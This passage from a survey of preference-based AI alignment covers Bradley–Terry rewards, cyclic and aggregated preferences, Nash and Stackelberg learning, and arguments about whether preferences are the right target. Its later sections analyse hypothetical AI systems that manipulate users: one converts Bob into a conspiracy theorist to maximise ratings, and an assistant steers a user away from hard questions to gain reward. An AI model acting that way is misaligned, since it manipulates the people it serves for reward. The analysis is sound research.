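On factual tasks, several orderings can reflect confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1's most common ordering places Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st. Two other orderings, which together account for 41% of its choices, place it third. This difference in population rankings seems unlikely to reflect competing values.

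To check whether the extra orderings improve predictions, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture did at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Some of the counts are therefore doubtful, such as the nearly five orderings estimated for OLMo's answers about cities. In simulations with known orderings, the method was also less accurate when there were five, so counts close to the limit deserve particular caution.

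The mixture of orderings does not explain all of the misfit. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to one ordering even though the earlier test had rejected a single ordering with independent noise. For OLMo on half-lives, the effective number of orderings was 1.00, yet the excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Something other than multiple orderings must be producing these violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separately identify correlated noise. They also have not confirmed the orderings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning or internal activity.

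The human figure needs to be interpreted differently because it comes from the pooled votes of many people, with uneven numbers of votes for each pair. A group's majority choices can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. In the human data, the most common ordering, with a weight of 59%, spares children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, spares doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15%. These orderings may belong to different people, so they are not evidence that any one person has several.

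### A model that allows cycles

The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not require any consistent ordering. Instead of one score, it gives each answer a list of numbers, arranged in pairs. With a single pair, answer A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, answer B has b₁ and b₂, and

P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

Longer lists add one such term for each pair of numbers. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the expression, so the chances of picking A and picking B always add to 100%. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the expression becomes a₁ − b₁, which gives the Bradley–Terry model with a₁ and b₁ as the scores.

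To produce a cycle, place the three answers at equal distances around a circle:

| Answer | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.866 |

For A and B, the expression is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5), or 0.866, so A beats B 70.4% of the time. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. No mixture of consistent orderings could produce all three rates.

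Zhang and colleagues report that their model outperformed a Bradley–Terry reward model by up to 5.6 percentage points on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward models. It also did far better on cyclic preferences, where the Bradley–Terry model barely beat guessing. But Zhang and colleagues constructed these cycles themselves by taking a dataset that rates answers on several criteria and comparing different pairs on different criteria. The result shows that the model can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them. The RewardBench gain doesn't show this either, because each test prompt comes with one preferred and one rejected answer, and a single score can represent any such pair. The gain may come from the model's greater flexibility in learning from data.

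Using the model also leaves a developer without a score to maximise. She can still train a language model to beat some other set of answers, but in the 70.4% cycle the result depends on which answers she chooses. Training against A favours C, training against C favours B, and training against B favours A.

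## Combining the comparisons of many people

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many raters. Even if every rater has a complete and transitive ranking, the pooled choices may not fit any ranking. Suppose three people rank the answers about dementia and driving:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. The percentages are the same as for one person whose ranking changes from day to day, and the Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases.

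Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters disagree, fitting a reward is both statistical estimation and a way to settle the disagreement, like a voting rule.

### The voting rule inside the Bradley–Terry fit

When each answer's score can vary independently, the best fit predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually received. So if raters also compare every pair equally often, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. Ranking by pairwise wins is the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Zermelo's work on chess ratings and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF in 2024.

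The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Contest | Votes | Actual share for the first answer | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3–2 | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 3–2 | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 5–0 | 100% | 82% |

A majority would choose A over either alternative, but B has seven wins in total, against six for A and two for C. B's fitted score is therefore 0.31 higher than A's, and C's is 1.24 lower than A's. With λ = 0.25 and a reference model that produces all three equally often, the trained model produces B 77% of the time and A 23%.

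That result is not obviously wrong, since two raters put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability, which helps compromise answers and hurts polarising ones. Critics reply that it also favours bland answers. A developer who fits a reward has adopted the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

The result also depends on which other answers are included, which is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two and gets the higher reward. Adding C puts B ahead, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B. If a copy of A with one spelling mistake is then added, and every rater places it just below A, A leads again by 11 wins to nine, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

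Near-copies of an answer also cause trouble for Luce's choice axiom, and language models produce them easily. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that near-copies can change Bradley–Terry rewards substantially. Procaccia and colleagues also propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so that ten versions of A count for little more than one. These weights depend on a measure of similarity, so the developer must decide which differences between answers matter.

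A common way to clean the data is to collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule again, because the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the five-rater example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the highest reward moves from B to A.

### When majority cycles occur

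When majority verdicts form a cycle, no single score can agree with all of them, whatever the voting rule. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no contest is tied, some reward agrees with every majority verdict exactly when the verdicts contain no cycle. The reward only has to order each pair as the majority does, and need not match the size of the majority. Even when such a reward exists, training may not find it. In the five-rater example, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would agree with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit does not produce that order.

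Checking sets of three answers is enough to tell whether there are any cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle.

Cycles are fairly rare with few answers but become more likely as the number of answers grows. If each of three raters picks one of the six possible rankings of A, B and C at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. Thirty answers contain ten separate sets of three, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 answers, it is at least 99.7%.

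Liu, Long and colleagues prove a more general result for any panel of three or more raters, including cases where some answers tend to do better than others. In their Luce model, each answer has a strength. A rater builds her ranking from the top down, each time picking one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its strength. If all strengths lie between two fixed positive limits, the probability that the panel's verdicts contain no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows. They conclude that RLHF cannot fully align a model with human preferences.

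The model they use does not support such a broad conclusion. It sets the share of the whole population that prefers A to B equal to A's strength divided by the sum of A's and B's strengths. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of each strength as the reward. A single score therefore reproduces the population's preferences exactly. Those preferences contain no cycles, so the cycles come from asking a small panel.

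For example, if answers A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, then 67% of the population prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. The majority verdicts of three randomly chosen raters form a cycle 2.5% of the time, and those of 101 raters do so less than 0.1% of the time. In the theorem, cycles become almost certain because the number of answers grows while the panel stays the same size. Many answers then have nearly equal strengths, so a few raters can easily reverse their order. If all strengths are equal, the population splits evenly on every pair, and equal scores are correct.

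The theorem says that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, not as the pool of annotators grows, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe it in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. A developer who asks a small panel of three people about hundreds of answers should therefore expect cycles in the majority verdicts, many of them among near ties. A cycle in a whole population requires structured disagreement, like that of the three raters at the start, which the Luce model rules out. How often people disagree about chat answers in this way is an empirical question that the theorem does not address.

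Whether a cycle appears in the data also depends on which answers the reward model can distinguish. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from treating different answers as identical and the other from preferences that no single score fits. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If the reward model cannot distinguish A from C, B wins half its comparisons against the pair and no cycle appears. The cycle appears if the model learns to distinguish them.

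They infer a trade-off in which a richer representation can make the fit worse. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chat answers, the loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But a richer model can always ignore the extra distinctions, so its best possible loss cannot be higher. In the example, the best loss is the same before and after the model learns to distinguish A from C. The experimental pattern may therefore reflect how the models learned from limited data more than a limit on what they could represent.

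### Unanimous verdicts that training can reverse

Social choice theorists assess voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a ranking, the rewards give the same ranking.

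The five-rater example violates majority consistency even though the reward function is unrestricted. In the same setting, the fit always satisfies Pareto optimality, because an answer that everyone ranks above another also wins more comparisons overall.

Real reward models cannot adjust each answer's score independently. A linear reward, for example, scores each answer by a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. Ge and colleagues (2024), whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, proved that for a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, a fitted linear reward can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

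Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one rater to explain how this can happen. In the version adapted in the table, the rater gives warmth twice as much weight as accuracy. The developer fits a weight for each feature, but the squares of the weights must add up to 1.

| Version | Accuracy | Warmth | Rater's own score | Fitted score |
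|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Much more accurate | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slightly warmer | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers the slightly warmer version to the draft, but the fitted reward ranks the warmer version lower. This happens because the accurate version differs greatly from the other two, so comparisons with it dominate the loss, and the developer reduces the loss most by putting nearly all the available weight on accuracy.

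Without the limit on the weights, the developer could scale them up until every comparison came out right. But disagreement among raters also acts as a limit. If some raters prefer accuracy and others prefer warmth, a large gap in either direction produces a large loss on the comparisons made by raters on the other side.

Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether a more flexible reward function or better data would remove the problem. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. In every row except the first, the raters' own preferences are linear in the features.

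| Reward function | Comparisons | Pareto optimality | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each answer | Every pair equally often | Holds | Can fail |
| Linear | No restriction | Can fail | Can fail |
| Polynomial of any fixed degree | No restriction | Can fail | Can fail |
| Network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights | No restriction | Can fail | Not shown |
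| Linear | Uniform directions and equal lengths | Holds under further assumptions | Can fail |

The last row describes an idealised dataset in which the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. It suggests that choosing comparisons carefully could protect unanimous verdicts, but the differences between real answers will not be spread so evenly.

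Ge and colleagues also proposed a different rule for linear rewards, which ranks answers by the majority contests they win but never puts an answer above one that every rater prefers to it. Rawat reports that this rule satisfies both axioms, but it does not work for all features. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy give the example of three answers with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can put them in ascending or descending order, but cannot put the middle one first. Ge and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that each rater's ranking is linear in the features.

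Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. New answers have no corrections, so the reward that a developer can use is still linear. A second version trades off the size of the corrections against the number of errors in the linear part. On a dataset of judgments about deliberation, this version reduced violations of unanimous and majority verdicts by 16% compared with an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

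The results on Pareto optimality prove that it can fail, but give little indication of how often it does. The linear results do not cover training the features together with the reward, which developers often do. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A reward that scores an answer above another that is better on all three would be hard to defend.

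### Nash learning as a two-player game

Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback. The developer trains a network, such as the general preference model, to predict how often people will prefer one answer to another, rather than to give each answer its own score. Two language models then play a game in which both answer the same prompt. Each model's payoff is the predicted probability that people prefer its answer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing how often it gives each answer.

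The symmetric cycle shows how this works. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A model that always gives A will lose two thirds of the time to an opponent that always gives C. Suppose instead that it gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. Its chances of winning are:

- against A: 1/2 + (c − b)/6
- against B: 1/2 + (a − c)/6
- against C: 1/2 + (b − a)/6

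The three differences add up to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one is negative and an opponent can exploit it. All three are zero only if a, b and c are equal, so the equilibrium gives each answer one third of the time and wins half of its contests against any opponent. Unlike a fitted reward, the equilibrium does not depend on how often raters compared each pair, as long as the predicted percentages are right.

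Social choice theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other answer by majority, the solution gives that answer every time. In the five-rater example, Nash learning always gives A, whereas the fitted reward favours B. These solutions leave out the KL penalty. In practice, developers penalise both players for moving away from the reference model, which preserves some of that model's variety.

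Liu, Long and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences. They prove that the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats all the others by majority. In their Luce model, the probability that one answer does beat all the others falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. For three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The result also depends on the panel of raters being small. In the whole population, the strongest answer beats every other, so Nash learning would give only that answer.

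A mixture also may not reflect how many people support each answer. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) solve the game for any three groups that each make up less than half of the population. The table shows the results of their formula for groups of 45%, 35% and 20%.

| Group's ranking | Share of raters | How often Nash learning gives the group's favourite |
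|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | 60% |
| B, C, A | 35% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 30% |

The 35% who prefer B get their favourite answer a third as often as the 20% who prefer C. B receives little weight because A beats it by 65 to 35, so an opponent could exploit a model that often gave B. The equilibrium protects a model from losing contests, but it doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers.

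### Letting a second answer respond to the first

Pásztor and colleagues propose Stackelberg learning, which makes the game sequential. A leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The same language model can play both roles. As the follower, it gets an instruction to improve the previous answer.

In the cycle, the follower does best by replying to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader can predict this, so it picks the answer that loses by the smallest margin. With groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, A loses to C 55% of the time, B loses to A 65% of the time, and C loses to B 80% of the time. The leader therefore always gives A. In the symmetric cycle, all three answers lose by the same margin, so the leader can choose any of them.

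The Stackelberg method has an advantage over the Nash method when a user can ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and a user likes A best. If a Nash model draws each answer independently, she has a 56% chance of seeing A within two attempts and a 70% chance within three. If the Stackelberg leader starts at random, her chance is 67% within two attempts and 100% within three, because the follower goes through the cycle without repeating an answer.

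Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods by training a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, with a learned preference model judging the results instead of people. The Stackelberg leader and the Nash model nearly tied, at 50.3% to 49.7%. The follower's answers beat the Nash model's in 59.4% of comparisons and the leader's in 60.5%. Asking the Nash model to improve its own answers produced no gain. Training a model to improve on a given answer therefore seems useful, but the result is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because a second attempt can help even when preferences fit a single ranking.

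In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower did better than the leader on a benchmark of general chat quality but worse on a test of following explicit instructions, where it scored 61.9% and the leader scored 71.7%.

### Distortion

Agreeing with majorities and winning contests are not the same as making people better off on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the difference with a concept from social choice theory called distortion. They assume that each user assigns every answer a utility from 0 to 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry model with her own utilities. A method's distortion is

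best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model,

in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 5 means that for some population, the method achieves only a fifth of the possible average.

Suppose answer A mentions a reporting rule that matters a lot to one family in ten. Those families give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. The other nine in ten slightly prefer B, giving it a utility of 0.025 and A a utility of 0. With β = 10, the first group nearly always picks A and the second picks B 56% of the time, so B wins 50.6% of all comparisons. Without a KL limit, RLHF and Nash learning would both always give B, for an average utility of 0.0225. Always giving A would achieve 0.1, about 4.4 times as much.

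Comparisons understate the difference because the logistic function flattens large gaps. The first group's preference is 40 times as strong as the second's, but it moves the choice probability only about eight times as far from 50%. A higher β increases the flattening, so more consistent raters' choices reveal less about how much each answer matters to them.

Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds, which are approximate for finite β and become more exact as β grows. If the trained model has a KL limit, the bounds compare it with the best model within the same limit.

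| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least β, at most a constant times β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, or has no upper bound |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee when each user supplies one comparison. RLHF's distortion has no upper bound when the developer selects the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF because the analysis treats the two methods as equivalent.

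The bounds clearly favour Nash learning, but they concern a worst-case population, so they do not predict how the methods would compare on typical users. They also assume a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and a language model that can produce any distribution of answers. Average utility is also a disputed goal, because it requires comparing one person's gains with another's.

Asking each person for more information may help more than changing the training method. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, while one is not. For example, several choices by the same person can distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly divided. How long raters take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

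### Costs and unsettled questions

Nash learning removes the assumption that one score fits everyone, but it introduces other problems. The developer still needs an accurate model of pairwise preferences, which Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain for open-ended tasks. Each player also trains against an opponent that keeps changing, which can slow or prevent convergence. When preferences form a cycle, the model chooses among responses at random, so someone who asks twice whether her father should be driving may get a blunt warning the first time and gentle encouragement the second.

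The equilibrium can also move in the wrong direction, giving an answer less often after it gains support. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, so that Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. One rater in ten then moves A from just below B to just above it, and A now beats B 70% of the time. In the new equilibrium, A's share falls to a quarter, as does B's, and C's rises to half. B has become riskier to give because it loses to A more often, and B is the only answer that beats C, which beats A.

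Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call the missing property monotonicity and note that the Borda count has it. Their main objection applies to both RLHF and Nash learning. If 50.1% of raters prefer A to B and the rest prefer B, both methods give A every time when there is no KL penalty. If two in every thousand raters then switch from A to B, both methods give B every time.

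One alternative is to give each answer as often as raters rank it first. Pairwise percentages do not contain enough information for this. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. But nobody ranks B first in the first population, while a third of raters do in the second.

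Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the comparisons, and choose a mixture that guarantees each group some minimum probability in proportion to its size. Their method also satisfies monotonicity and Pareto efficiency. However, it may often give answers that a majority would reject, so they include a setting that moves the mixture towards the majority's choice. Proportional variety seems reasonable for questions of taste, but a developer would not want a model to answer wrongly 20% of the time about whether someone is fit to drive because 20% of raters preferred the wrong answer.

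With any of these methods, the developer still has to decide who the raters should be, and that choice can change the result. In the five-rater example, Nash learning always gives A. If one rater who ranks the answers A, B, C is replaced by someone who ranks them B, C, A, then B beats both alternatives and Nash learning always gives B. The fitted reward puts B first in both cases, so it happens to be more stable here. The developer also has to decide whether the panel should resemble all users or only the people who ask about a parent with dementia, and whether a doctor's comparison should count for more than a carer's.

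## Whether preferences are the right target

Suppose the woman who asked about her father's driving has a complete and consistent ranking of all possible answers, and a reward model reproduces it exactly. It is still an open question whether an assistant should give the answer she ranks highest.

### The case for satisfying preferences

The best-known defence of preferences as the target comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are, which gives it a reason to ask before it acts, and it should learn about them from human behaviour.

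Suppose the assistant could book a driving assessment for the father. The booking has a value of 10 to the woman if she wants it and −10 if she does not, and asking her subtracts 1 for time and annoyance. The table shows the expected value of each option.

| Chance that she wants the booking | Book without asking | Do nothing | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |

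The assistant should ask in the first case and book in the second. The reason to ask therefore weakens as the machine becomes more confident, and disappears if the machine has learned her ranking without error. This gives little protection against a machine that is confident and wrong.

Russell uses "preference" broadly, for everything a person cares about, including other people and moral concerns. The woman might enjoy reading answer B more but rank A higher because it does more to protect other drivers. In this sense, satisfying her preferences is different from pleasing her. A defender can also appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution.

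For groups, defenders often cite a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences and the AI system's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the system prefers x to y whenever every person does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

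The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial person who did not know whose place she would occupy should consider each place equally likely.

There is also a political argument for preferences. A developer who overrides what people want has to rely on someone else's judgment, often the developer's own.

### What a ranking leaves out

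Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking records only the result. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. A user had written "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely asked what this meant, but the annotator preferred the longer one, which picked out the two nonsense words. A developer might conclude that the annotator likes detail, but the stated reason was tone. The other answer seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

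The two explanations lead to different answers to the next prompt. But this is an objection to learning from a limited number of comparisons. A complete ranking of every answer to every prompt would put dismissive answers low wherever the annotator disliked them, so predicting her choices would not require knowing her reasons.

Reasons would still matter when people disagree. Edelman and colleagues describe a dispute in which one side defends free speech because it helps people find the truth, and the other would limit harmful speech to protect dignity and safety. Each side can answer the other's argument, and either might change its mind. A system with only two opposed rankings can calculate a compromise but cannot tell whether either side has a good argument.

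### Preferences that change

A ranking learned correctly today may be out of date next year. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with age, hunger and the passage of time. People often plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. After choosing between two options, they tend to value the chosen one more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Wording also affects preferences, as when people favour a medical treatment more if told its survival rate than if told the equivalent death rate. Most of this research is not about chat assistants, so it does not show how much an assistant changes what its users want.

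*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a person's preferences as a reward function that can change at each step, partly because of the actions of the AI system meant to satisfy those preferences. The value of an event can then depend on which version of the person judges it.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first showing at −100. That showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three showings add up to 100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects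 what the user wants at that moment.

Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into that life.

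They compare eight possible objectives for such cases. Each one either allows influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. They also note that one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether influence is bad. If the system had introduced Bob to exercise classes instead, with the same ratings, many people would approve.

A defender might reply that people also have preferences about how their preferences should change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both times she is expressing a view about which of her preferences should count, so the assistant cannot decide which instruction to follow by appealing to such views. The reply works better when her preferences change only because she has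 learned something, since the assistant can then aim at what she would want once informed.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging AI systems by how they affect the development of people's preferences. They say changes should be coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and that people should endorse them on reflection. These requirements are sensible, but a ranking does not supply such standards for how preferences ought to change.

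### Steering people towards easier requests

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related incentive. An assistant that maximises its total reward over many requests could get more reward by persuading the woman to ask for things that are easier to do well. They propose giving the assistant complete preferences about how to handle any fixed sequence of requests, but no preference between different sequences. It would then have a reason to answer well but no reason to influence what she asks for.

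This may not work if the assistant can commit to a plan in advance. Suppose it can either answer the woman's question or get her to change the subject, and it does each half the time because it has no preference between them. Its answer would be good in 90% of cases and poor in 10%, and it can tell which before deciding. The table compares this default with a plan to get her to change the subject in every case where the answer would be poor and in 44.4% of the other cases.

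| | Good answer | Poor answer | Change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Plan | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Under the plan, the subject changes just as often, but good answers replace all the poor ones. An assistant that prefers good answers to poor ones would therefore adopt the plan and steer her away from hard questions. The remedy removes any reason to change the subject more often overall, but the assistant still has a reason to time the changes so that it avoids hard questions.

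### Malicious and adapted preferences

Some preferences seem to deserve no weight. Suppose a thousand people would each gain 1 unit of utility from seeing a humiliating fake video of a man who would lose 500. The equally weighted sum of their utilities is higher if the video is made. Harsanyi himself excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and malice from the sum. Excluding them gives the right result here, but requires a moral judgment about which preferences count. Expected utility theory cannot supply that judgment, because its axioms require only that preferences be consistent.

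A defender can reply that the judgment is itself a preference in Russell's broad sense, since most people want AI systems to ignore malice. This may be true, but then the man's protection depends on how many people want this and how strongly. If the thousand viewers sincerely think he deserves humiliation, their moral preferences also favour the video.

Preferences can also adapt to deprivation, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. After years of caring for her father alone, the woman may have stopped wanting a free weekend because she never gets one. An assistant that follows her ranking might never mention respite care, which gives carers a break.

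Information may correct some preferences. A woman caring for a parent might want respite care if she knew it was available. But she might also believe that a good daughter never takes a break, and more facts may not change that belief. Edelman and colleagues argue that attempts to correct preferences bring in standards from outside those preferences. For example, some welfare economists disregard choices made under conditions such as addiction, but a preference ordering does not specify which conditions to disregard.

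Critics of preferences can also make mistakes. The woman may have thought carefully about her duty to her father, and treating her view as a symptom would be disrespectful. The assistant can mention respite care and leave the decision to her, which gives her a new option without overriding her ranking.

### Ratings that are not preferences

Much of the data that developers call human preferences may instead record judgments about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge which answer better meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless. A rater may like one answer better but pick the other because the guidelines put accuracy first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that methods such as RLHF often align systems with norms already, although developers describe these methods as matching preferences.

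The distinction affects how a developer should combine ratings. If raters report which joke they enjoy, there is a good case for counting everyone equally. If they report whether a text is antisemitic and most do not recognise the trope it uses, equal votes will give the wrong result. In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. These answers are evidence of what users would enjoy, but they do not settle whether the model should write the stories, and the researchers suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

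If the ratings count as preferences because the guidelines express what the developer prefers, then the target is a company's preferences. This weakens the argument that preferentism protects people from other people's judgment. If the ratings are treated as judgments instead, the developer still assumes a single ranking by fitting one score to them.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages, which keep a person's values separate for longer than a single utility does:

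1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure for each value rates or ranks the options. The woman might consider whether each answer mentions what her family must report, how kind it is and how quickly she can read it.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these results against each other as far as she can in this situation. She might insist on the reporting rule and have no settled view on how much kindness is worth a longer read.
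3. **Decide.** She acts on the resulting order, which may have gaps. If A and B mention the rule and C does not, she rejects C and may accept either of the others.

In the second stage, a person might give one value absolute priority over another, set a minimum for one while maximising the other, or combine them into a weighted score. Only the first and last of these methods would normally rank every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to make complete trade-offs in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and accept that a single reward can be appropriate there.

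Evaluating an output can also be more complicated than scoring a feature of the text. Judging whether an answer is helpful requires working out what the user is trying to do and whether the answer would help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could approximate concepts like helpfulness, because they have learned how people use words like "helpful".

The model explains how a person can have firm preferences about some answers and none about others. But the model would be hard to learn from people's choices. Many combinations of reward and bias already fit the same behaviour, and this model adds several evaluations and a rule for combining them, none of which a developer can observe directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not test the model on data. They offer it as a description of how people decide, so a developer would still need a separate argument about what an assistant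 should do.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, helps her make hard choices without making them for her, and supports her values even when they conflict with a passing request. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them.

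Preferences still matter under this proposal because the assistant has to learn what each user wants to help her, but the norms determine how it should respond. If the woman asks for a letter that hides her father's diagnosis from his insurer, the assistant can understand what she wants and still decline to write it.

The people a system affects should agree on its norms. For questions about driving with dementia, they would include patients, families, doctors and other road users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This approach also does not require any company to build a system that impartially serves all humanity, which they consider politically unrealistic.

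When people cannot agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that each group could use its own system, provided it has little effect on outsiders. Otherwise, developers might use norms that the parties would accept if they negotiated. This second option brings back some of the difficulties with idealised preferences, because someone has to predict what people would accept and decide what counts as a fair negotiation. Li warns that participatory methods, such as actual negotiation, place the burden of stating values on communities, and could worsen existing inequalities because some communities are better equipped to do this.

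Norms that only set minimum requirements need no ranking of outputs, but Wang's objection about incomparable options still applies when norms conflict. An agreement can settle some conflicts in advance, for instance by putting safety before tact, but it cannot cover every case.

Part of the dispute may also be verbal, as Dale and Saad suggested about the term "human preferences". If preferences include people's views about fair procedures and good assistants, a preferentist can support the same norms as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The two sides would still disagree about why those norms have authority. Preferentists hold that the norms matter because people want them, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that they must be justifiable to everyone they affect.

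### Thick models of value

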